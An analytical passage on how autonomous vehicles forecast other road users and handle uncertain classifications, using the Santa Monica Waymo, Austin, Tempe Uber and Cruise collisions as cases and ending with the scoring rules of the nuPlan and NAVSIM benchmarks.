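Drivers respond to each other, so a car that wants to merge needs to estimate whether the driver alongside will make room. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much weight a person gives to somebody else's outcome compared with their own:

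$$U = r_{\text{self}}\cos\varphi + r_{\text{other}}\sin\varphi$$

The two *r* terms measure how well each party does, and the angle φ is the driver's orientation. A driver at 0° cares only about their own progress, one at 45° weighs both equally, and one at 90° cares only about the other person.

Suppose that making room delays a driver by 1 unit and refusing delays the merging car by 3. The driver's utility is −cos φ for making room and −3 sin φ for refusing, so they make room if tan φ is greater than one third, an angle above about 18°. The software can therefore rule out the lower angles if it detects the driver easing off, or the higher ones if the driver closes the gap. Schwarting and colleagues make this estimate continuously while the drivers interact, and treat the encounter as a game in which each driver chooses the best response to the other.

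Including this estimate reduced errors in predicted trajectories by 25% on recordings of real highway traffic. That is a large improvement for one extra number per driver, but it does not mean that crashes would fall by 25%.

The label "vehicle" is the same for a courteous driver and an aggressive one, so estimating how selfish a driver is from their behaviour adds information that the label lacks. The estimate can also be dangerously wrong. A driver who slows down may be making room, or may be reading a message and about to speed up again. A self-driving car that mistakes distraction for courtesy moves into a gap that could close, while the opposite mistake delays it by a few seconds. It would be safer for the car to act on evidence of selfishness at once and to require more evidence before relying on a driver's generosity.

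### Tracking filled space

All these methods start from a separate object with a tracking history, so they can't predict the movement of anything the detector doesn't recognise as an object. Occupancy maps avoid this problem by dividing the ground around the car into small cells and estimating whether each one is filled.

In a basic version, a lidar return from a cell raises the probability that something is there, and a beam that passes through the cell lowers it. If a return is four times as likely from a filled cell as from an empty one, the first return raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Cells behind an obstacle get no new evidence, so the map should mark them as unknown rather than empty.

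Flow adds movement. Each filled cell gets a velocity **v**, estimated from how the pattern of filled cells shifts between scans, and the software moves the contents of the map accordingly:

$$O_{t+\Delta t}(x) = O_t(x - \mathbf{v}\,\Delta t)$$

A cell will soon be filled if something nearby is moving toward it. A woman pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags may not match any class on the list, but she still appears as a patch of filled cells moving sideways at walking pace, which a planner can brake for.

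Researchers now train neural networks to produce such maps. *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Mahjourian, Kim and colleagues, 2022) predicts future occupancy and flow, as well as "speculative" road users, who are hidden but may come into view. The system starts with objects that other software has already detected, so using such a map does not by itself make a planner independent of labels.

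*UnO* (2024), by Agro, Sykora and colleagues, goes further by training its network on lidar recordings without human labels. *DIO*, a 2025 successor from several of the same researchers, partly reverses this approach by dividing the filled space back into individual objects, and it can use the output of an ordinary detector.

A harm model or a school bus rule still needs labelled objects, because a patch of moving cells has no known mass, fragility or legal right of way. Maps also tend to blur the further ahead they predict, as each patch spreads over every place it could go. They are most useful as a second check on the labelled objects, with a simple rule that the car should avoid anything solid about to be in its way.

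### Late evidence and false alarms

All these methods can respond only after the behaviour starts. A child behind a parked van, for example, has no tracking history, has broken no rule and occupies no visible cell.

Software can place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each blocked view, as Koschi and Althoff do. If a child runs out at 3 m/s from behind a vehicle parked a metre from the car's path, she is visible for a third of a second before she reaches that path. Even if the car reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s², it can slow by only 2.7 m/s (6 mph) in that time. To guarantee never hitting such a child, it would have to pass every parked vehicle at about 6 mph.

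Reacting to weaker signs has a drawback too, because the car brakes unnecessarily more often. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 people near a kerb are about to step out, and 4 of them turn their head or shoulders first. If 100 of the other 995 make the same movement, the car brakes for 104 people, of whom only 4 were about to step out. Waiting another half-second for a second sign would remove many of the false alarms, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. Constant unnecessary braking also harms people, because it causes rear-end crashes and leads pedestrians to ignore what a slowing car means.

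Slowing down slightly avoids much of this dilemma, because it causes little disruption if the alarm is false and shortens the stopping distance if it is real. The planner can also slow the car because of its location, before any road user has done anything to prompt it.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo car, went towards its front and ran across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo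 car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's fast reaction probably spared her a much worse injury.

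The post does not name the model, but it may be the one in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022). That model sets a demanding standard for reactions because it represents a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In Waymo's simulations, the model driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes by braking or swerving.

But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, at the moment the girl appears. Whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there is a separate question, and the speeds Waymo published allow a rough answer about how much it matters. For a car that brakes equally hard over the same distance, the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds is fixed:

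$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253, \qquad \sqrt{253} \approx 15.9$$

A car travelling at just under 16 mph when the girl appeared at that distance would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation is approximate, because Waymo rounded its speeds and a slower car would have been somewhere else on the street when she ran out. By the same method, the car's advantage over the human model amounts to braking about 0.3 seconds earlier, which helped the girl less than driving 2 mph slower would have.

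Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, notes in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. In his view, a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school run beforehand and avoided a panic stop, or taken another route. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to companies calling robotaxi crashes unavoidable when the risk was visible in the surroundings. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* also interprets Koopman's standard as placing more weight on the car's level of caution than on its reaction time.

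NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. These were visible evidence about the street, though not behaviour by the girl. Waymo's own research gives some support to Koopman's argument. In its 2022 post, the company reported that in an earlier study its simulated car had prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a turning vehicle.

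In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, defends Waymo by saying that its cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. The car was well within the 25 mph limit at the crash site, but about 40 feet earlier the limit was 15 mph.

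Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. This doesn't follow from the published figures. A car leaving the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 7 metres by accelerating gently, at about 0.9 m/s². If that is what happened, the car obeyed both limits but sped up beside a queue of vehicles that were letting children out. The lower limit is meant to protect children, so a planner shouldn't treat the end of the zone as the end of the danger when children are still nearby.

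NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to establish whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, whether it obeyed posted speed limits, and what it did after the impact. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify school zones, children and groups of children, but the public version of Waymo's reply omits the answers. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March, and The Straits Times mentioned both investigations in November 2026 without reporting findings from either. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, had asked Waymo in the Axios article to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

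### Remembering an officer's signal

A self-driving car can also see evidence in time and then lose sight of it. This seems to have happened in the collision that led to Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, number 26E-087. According to a summary of the filing by AutoSpies, a car news site, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection on 8 May 2026, and one of them signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

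Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report that probably describes the same crash, though the public copy omits the day. According to that report, the collision happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m. The Waymo car entered the intersection after cross traffic had cleared, then slowed to give way to a car that an officer had directed in. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, but a tow truck had to remove both vehicles. It doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop, which makes the crash look like an ordinary failure to yield.

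Neither account explains how the software stored the officer's signal, or whether it did. Tracking software often deletes an object that has been missing for a set time, to keep the map free of things that have gone. Deleting a pedestrian hidden behind a van is already risky, and deleting an officer is worse because the officer's instruction to stop remains in force. Software can also lose a person's history when it changes their label.

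Bayes' rule shows what the car should conclude when it can't see the officer. Suppose it is 95% sure that the officer is still holding it back. If a lorry blocks the view, the chance of not seeing the officer is 100% whether or not they are still there, so the belief stays at 95%. If the view is open and the software would miss a visible officer only 5% of the time, not seeing one reduces the belief to 49%. The software therefore has to represent why it can't see the officer, as well as that it can't.

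Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Remembering a signal forever would create the opposite problem, since officers leave and traffic lights come back on. The planner needs a condition for ending the wait, such as a new signal or a clear view of an intersection with no officer in it. A time limit alone would only delay the mistake. A car that has lost sight of an officer is better off standing still and asking a remote assistant, even if the drivers behind it lose patience. Many human drivers would creep forward for a better view, but in Austin moving forward led to the collision.

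## Acting when the class label is uncertain or wrong

A self-driving car can keep a person in view and still lose the record of her movements if its software deletes that record whenever her label changes. Uber's test software did this in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. A modified Volvo was driving itself north along Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on.

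From the car's data, the NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
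| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
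| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | None recorded | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds because it was preparing for a planned right turn, not because of her.

### How each new label erased the evidence

The software assigned goals to objects based on their class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history to forecast a path, but when the label changed, it did not use the object's earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software predicted that they would stay where they were, and did not treat them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

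Each time the software changed the woman's label, it had no earlier position to compare with her current one, so it usually predicted that she would stand still. Whenever a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles do, rather than cross the road.

At 1.5 seconds, the error led the software to propose passing the "stationary" object on the right, the direction she was walking. By the time the label changed again, 0.3 seconds later, the plan no longer worked.

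The correct label might not have saved her either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could forecast her crossing from her measured speed, but only if it kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect people to cross in the middle of the block on this route. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians.

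### Whether the car could have stopped

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what the lost history cost. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand. At 2.6 seconds, when the software first labelled her a bicycle, it was therefore about 48 metres away, travelling at 19.9 m/s. Uber let the system brake at up to 7 m/s² and build up that braking at up to 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the build-up plus the distance covered at full braking:

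$$d = \left[19.9 \times 1.4 - \tfrac{5}{6}\times 1.4^3\right] + \frac{(19.9-4.9)^2}{2\times 7} \approx 25.6 + 16.1 \approx 42\ \text{m}$$

That leaves 6 metres, which the car would cover in 0.3 seconds. By then its lidar had been following the woman for 2.6 seconds, long enough for even a constant-velocity forecast to show her heading for the car's lane. Software that had kept her tracking history could probably have stopped the car within Uber's limits if it had acted almost immediately. A full stop might not have been necessary, since slowing the car would also have given her more time to cross.

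Other design decisions removed the remaining chances to avoid the crash or reduce its force. If avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than the limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to intervene. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact.

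Removing the one-second pause would have made little difference without also raising the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres away when it detected the emergency. If it had started braking immediately under the old limit, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

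Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

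The labelling error explains why the software failed, but it does not by itself explain why nothing else stopped the car. The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

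### Keeping the track when the label changes

The simplest remedy is to keep an object's tracking history however the software labels it. Uber made this change after the crash and also allowed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block. In the company's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 labelled the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because the label was also correct, the simulation does not show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped on its own.

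The NTSB report does not explain why Uber discarded the history. One plausible reason is that a new label sometimes means the tracker has jumped to a different object. If it jumps from a parked car to a cyclist a metre away in a tenth of a second, the combined history implies a speed of 10 m/s, and the car may brake for a movement that never happened. But a changed label is a poor test for such a jump. A woman walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm in a tenth of a second, and a series of small movements in one direction is good evidence of a single object, even if the label changes each time.

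### Carrying every label forward

Even with the history kept, the planner still relies on the most probable label. Many classifiers produce a probability for every label, and the spread of those probabilities is called class uncertainty. A planner that receives only the top label does not get this information.

Suppose the software gives an object ahead a 60% probability of being a bicycle, 30% of being a pedestrian and 10% of being something unknown. If the car carries on, the chance of a collision is 1% if the object is a bicycle riding along the next lane, 60% if it is a pedestrian crossing the road, and 30% if it is unknown. A planner that uses only the top label sees a 1% risk. One that uses all three weights each chance by the probability of its label:

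$$P(\text{collision}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{collision}\mid c) = 0.006 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.216$$

The risk is about 22%, and most of it comes from a label that the first planner discarded. The planner can calculate expected harm the same way by multiplying each term by the injury expected for that class.

The planner should calculate the risk of each possible path separately and then average the risks, rather than averaging the paths. If an object could be a bicycle continuing along the lane or a pedestrian walking across it, the average path runs diagonally between the two, where neither is likely to go.

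Probabilities also conceal how much evidence lies behind them. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, use a network that produces a positive number α for each class instead of a bare probability. The probability of a class is its share of the total, and a second measure shows how unfamiliar the object is:

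$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

where *C* is the number of classes. Values of 6, 3 and 1 give the probabilities in the example, and so do 60, 30 and 10. But *u* is 0.3 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The first network has seen little that resembles this object, while the second has seen plenty and finds it ambiguous. Waiting for a closer look is more likely to help with the ambiguous object than with one that resembles nothing in the training data.

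All of this depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. With a well-calibrated classifier, about 300 of every 1,000 objects given a 30% chance of being a pedestrian are pedestrians. An overconfident classifier might rate the object in the example as 97% bicycle, 2% pedestrian and 1% unknown. The same formula then gives a collision risk of 2.5%, so carrying every label forward restores very little of the lost warning. A label that keeps switching, as the woman's did in Tempe, should make the software less confident even if each label has a high probability when it appears.

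### Planning for the worst plausible class

A planner can avoid relying on precise probabilities by preparing for the worst plausible class. With a cut-off of 5%, it would consider all three labels for the object and act on the 60% collision risk for a pedestrian. This rule is easy to explain and works whether the true probability of a pedestrian is 15% or 50%. Its weakness is that the planner ignores any class below the cut-off. With the overconfident classifier's estimate of 2%, it would ignore the pedestrian label and again act on a risk of 1%.

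The planner has to work out what would happen under each possible label before it can tell which is worst, because the worst class depends on the situation. For an object at the side of the road, it is usually a pedestrian who might step out. For an object directly ahead, something stationary may be worse than a cyclist riding away from the car. A car travelling at 20 m/s closes on a fallen box at 20 m/s, but if the object is a cyclist riding away at 5 m/s, the car closes at only 15 m/s.

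The class with the most dangerous predicted movement may not be the one with the strictest legal duty or the highest expected injury. The planner can make the most cautious assumption about movement, legal duty and injury separately, even if no single object could have all those properties. This favours safety, but it makes the car slower around anything that is hard to identify.

### A test of class uncertainty in planning

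Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about class uncertainty improves driving in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. They compared two trajectory predictors built on the same underlying network. HAICU uses the probability of each class as well as an object's movement, whereas Trajectron++ leaves out the class probabilities. Both predictors forecast several possible paths, each with a bell-shaped spread of positions around it.

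The researchers gave both sets of forecasts to the same planner. For each path the other vehicle might take, the planner draws a region that should contain that vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, enlarges the region to allow for the size of both vehicles, and keeps the car outside it. The planner's first command has to suit all the possible futures, but later commands can differ between them, so the car can prepare for several outcomes without committing to one.

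They ran closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next, on a public benchmark called nuPlan. They also tested a baseline that assumed every road user would keep a constant velocity. The overall scores, where higher is better, were:

| Forecasts from | Looking 3 seconds ahead | Looking 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

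HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at 8 seconds is large compared with the standard errors, which range from 0.04 to 0.06. Its lead over the constant-velocity baseline is much less certain, and at 3 seconds the two are practically equal.

The main limitation of these results is that nuPlan contains no class probabilities. HAICU was trained on a dataset that includes them, but in the driving test it could not use this information, which is what distinguishes it from Trajectron++. The scores therefore don't measure how much a planner gains from knowing that an object is 60% likely to be a bicycle and 30% likely to be a pedestrian. The forecasting results are more direct evidence. On the dataset with class probabilities, the best of five HAICU forecasts was off by an average of 0.63 metres over 3 seconds, against 0.72 metres for Trajectron++. On nuPlan, HAICU had the larger error, at 0.38 metres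 against 0.33.

Shah and colleagues attribute the better driving with HAICU to better calibration, but their measurements support this only in part. HAICU's forecasts gave more probability than Trajectron++'s to what other vehicles went on to do. But on a direct measure of calibration error, the two predictors tied at 0.13 over 8 seconds, and HAICU was slightly worse over 3 seconds. The constant-velocity baseline gave extremely little probability to what happened, because its spread was fixed and narrow, yet driving was better with it than with Trajectron++. The researchers note that many vehicles in nuPlan move at close to constant velocity, which may explain much of this.

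They also changed how much uncertainty HAICU passed to the planner. Cutting the variance to a quarter raised the car's progress from 60% to 70% of the distance an expert driver covered, but reduced the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Doubling the variance also reduced the time to collision, to 1.8 seconds, although the margins of error were wide. Overstating uncertainty therefore did not make the car safer, and is not a reliable substitute for measuring uncertainty properly.

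### Checking labels against other drivers

People driving nearby can see things the car has missed, so the software can use their behaviour as separate evidence. If several cars ahead move out of the same lane with no junction nearby, something is probably blocking it. If traffic is flowing across an intersection from the side, the car's own light is probably red. Kimbrell and colleagues turned such observations into logical rules and used them to check the output of a camera system in CARLA, a driving simulator.

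The software labels what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes, and looks for groups of at least two that do the same thing in the same area within 20 seconds. When a group's behaviour contradicts what the cameras report, the software's rules override the cameras. In one rainy simulation, the camera system detected 14% of red lights alone and 99% with the rules. The improvement varied considerably between simulated towns, and in one the combined system still detected only 21% of red lights.

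In another test, with stopped vehicles blocking the road, the combined system scored 100%. But every recording contained both an obstruction and a group of cars changing lanes to avoid it, so the test could not show whether the rules would raise false alarms.

This study did not test whether the rules could tell a pedestrian from a bicycle. They would probably be better at detecting that something is in the road than at identifying it. Detection alone would still have been useful in Tempe if other cars had been braking or swerving. The method relies on copying other drivers, so it works only when they have noticed the danger, and it cannot help a car that is alone at night.

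### Misclassifying a collision

Software also labels events, and mislabelling one can be just as dangerous as mislabelling a road user. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet because it had misclassified the collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from a law firm's report and the findings of Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause.

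The car began tracking the woman 38 seconds before hitting her. She entered a crosswalk against the signal and crossed the car's lane. While she was in the lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating was inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian.

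Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the next lane. The software predicted movements for her and for a human-driven Nissan in that lane that indicated a possible collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first, so a system that relied on the nearest driver's reactions would have had no warning either.

Less than a second after that impact, the Cruise software stopped tracking her, and from then on it recognised her only intermittently. The crash threw her into the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, according to Exponent's analysis, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later, too late to prevent an impact at 18.6 mph. The software was responding to occupied space ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. In other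 words, it planned for the worst plausible class, and Koopman counts this response among the things that went right.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed for recall 23E-086, explains that after a crash, the car's software chose whether to stay put or pull over based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

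The diagnosis relied on tracking data from just before contact, when the woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar could barely detect her. According to Exponent's report, as quoted by The Autopian, only her raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane, was in the lidar's view. The mistake is understandable, but other evidence contradicted the diagnosis. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian as late as 0.3 seconds before the impact.

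The car stopped with the woman underneath it and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel, without identifying the cause. According to the law firm's report, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Early news reports described the perception system as more accurate than Koopman's timeline supports. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. This was true for most of the sequence, but not the last two seconds. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the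 accident. Yet Exponent also listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter its lane as a contributing factor, and Koopman points out that the car had enough information to recognise a dangerous situation.

The Cruise car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian without foreseeing the Nissan's crash. Even if it had been 95% sure of a side impact, a 5% chance that somebody was under the wheels was a very good reason to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that, after hitting a pedestrian, the car wait for remote confirmation before it moves. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

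### False alarms and missed hazards

Cruise had reasons for making its cars pull over after a collision. Koopman describes earlier tension with San Francisco over robotaxis that blocked roads and obstructed emergency crews, and a car that stays put after every slight bump adds to that problem. Uber said it suppressed braking because false alarms would have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking can be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but found that Uber's decision not to brake for unavoidable crashes increased the risk.

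Needless braking can hurt people too. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, and a car that brakes for good reason can also be rear-ended, so the figure shows only that the danger is real.

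A comparison like the one in the Hand formula gives a threshold for braking. If a missed hazard does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the chance of a hazard needs to satisfy

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, an emergency stop is justified when the risk of hitting them is above about 0.1%. Even the 1% risk from the top label in the earlier example is above that, so the car would brake hard for a large share of the cyclists it met.

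Here too, slowing down slightly is often better than braking hard or doing nothing. In the Tempe crash, the car was 48 metres from the object 2.6 seconds before impact, and its classification of the object was uncertain. If the car had held its speed for another second, it would have needed 28.3 metres to stop at 7 m/s², with only 28.1 metres left, even without allowing time for the brakes to build up. If it had slowed at 2 m/s² during that second, it would have needed 22.9 metres, with about 29 left. If the object had then turned out to be a cyclist keeping to the next lane, the car would have lost about 4.5 mph.

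The software also needs to distinguish uncertainty about whether an object is there from uncertainty about what it is. Uber's one-second pause gave the system time to verify the hazard. That makes sense for an object that has just appeared, but the sensors had been detecting something in the road for 4.4 seconds when the pause began. If the software had kept the woman's tracking history, it would have forecast her path better, and another second of checking would have been harder to justify.

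After the crash, Uber gradually removed the pause and allowed hard braking even when braking could only make an impact less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At 25 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, compared with 28 metres at the Tempe car's speed. The slower car can therefore brake hard later, when an object is much closer and probably easier to identify.

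Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge this balance, because hazards are rare. When Kimbrell and colleagues put animals on the road that the camera system had not been trained on, it detected none of them. It was still right in at least 93% of frames, because most frames contained no animal. With an extra check that ran only when the system was unusually uncertain, it detected the animals in about 30% of the frames where they appeared and raised no false alarms, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points.

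## Putting the goal into planners that learn from data

Anyone can read and change the settings in Autoware's crosswalk rule, but a planner that learns from data has no such settings. Its neural network takes in sensor data, combines it using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a trajectory. During training, software adjusts the weights until the trajectories score well on some measure. If the car then stops for people at crosswalks, that behaviour comes from a pattern spread across the weights, so an engineer who wants the car to wait two seconds longer has nothing obvious to edit.

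Engineers can still influence the network by training it on recordings of careful human drivers, rewarding and penalising the trajectories it produces, or checking each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo and NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops driving software, have used all three methods.

### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what a human driver did in the same situation. A simple version penalises the squared distance between the two trajectories:

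$$L = \lVert x_{\text{network}} - x_{\text{human}} \rVert^2$$

This formula measures how far the network's path is from the human's, not how dangerous the path is. If the human passed a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, the network gets the same penalty for leaving 1 metre as for leaving 2.

*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the driving benchmark of the same name, describes how badly closeness to the human driver's path can mislead as a measure. On an older dataset, networks given only the car's own recent motion, with no information about the road, matched the best results on this measure. About three quarters of the scenes involved simple straight driving, so continuing as before was usually right.

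Recordings of good driving also contain few emergencies. A small error can take the car into a situation that no recorded driver was in, where it makes larger errors. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024, *Towards learning-based planning*) collected 1,282 hours of driving in four cities for the nuPlan benchmark. They told their drivers to drive safely, and left out night and heavy rain because their automatic labelling would have worked less well. The Tempe and Cruise collisions both happened at night, so a planner trained only on nuPlan would have had no examples of driving in those conditions.

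TransFuser, a network that learned mainly by imitation, scored 100% for comfort and 97.7% for avoiding at-fault collisions in NAVSIM's tests, which used difficult scenes lasting only four seconds. Human driving gives a network constant examples of smoothness but very few of how to avoid a crash.

### Rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, the network tries out trajectories and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Waymo does this in simulation. A separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving on criteria ranging from safety and traffic law to braking comfort. Waymo's description of the method gives no reward values, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reward penalises hitting a cyclist more than hitting a car, or penalises hitting a cat at all. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company published this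 description after deadly incidents involving pets.

The public benchmarks are much more open about their scoring. Both nuPlan and NAVSIM multiply a trajectory's score by 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone multiplies it by 0.5, and in nuPlan hitting several objects brings it to 0. The remaining marks come from a weighted average, which in NAVSIM's original version gives:

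$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* is the collision multiplier, and *DAC* is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. *EP* is progress, compared with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. *TTC* is time to collision, which falls to 0 if, at any moment, continuing at the same speed and heading would cause an at-fault collision within a second. *C* is comfort, which falls to 0 if the car brakes harder than 4.05 m/s² or exceeds certain other limits. *iPad* (2025), a paper on a learned planner, lists these limits. nuPlan's average also includes the speed limit, and its weights are 5 each for time to collision and progress, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

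Suppose a trajectory makes 90% of the possible progress, stays on the road and drives smoothly, but clips a cone. *NC* is 0.5, and *TTC* is 0 because the car was heading for the cone just before the impact. The score is 0.5 × 1 × (4.5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.27. The table compares this with other trajectories that stay on the road, using illustrative progress figures.

| What happens | NC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
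|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| It clips a cone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| It hits a pedestrian | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It bumps another car at walking pace | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It keeps going and a pedestrian gets clear with under a second to spare | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
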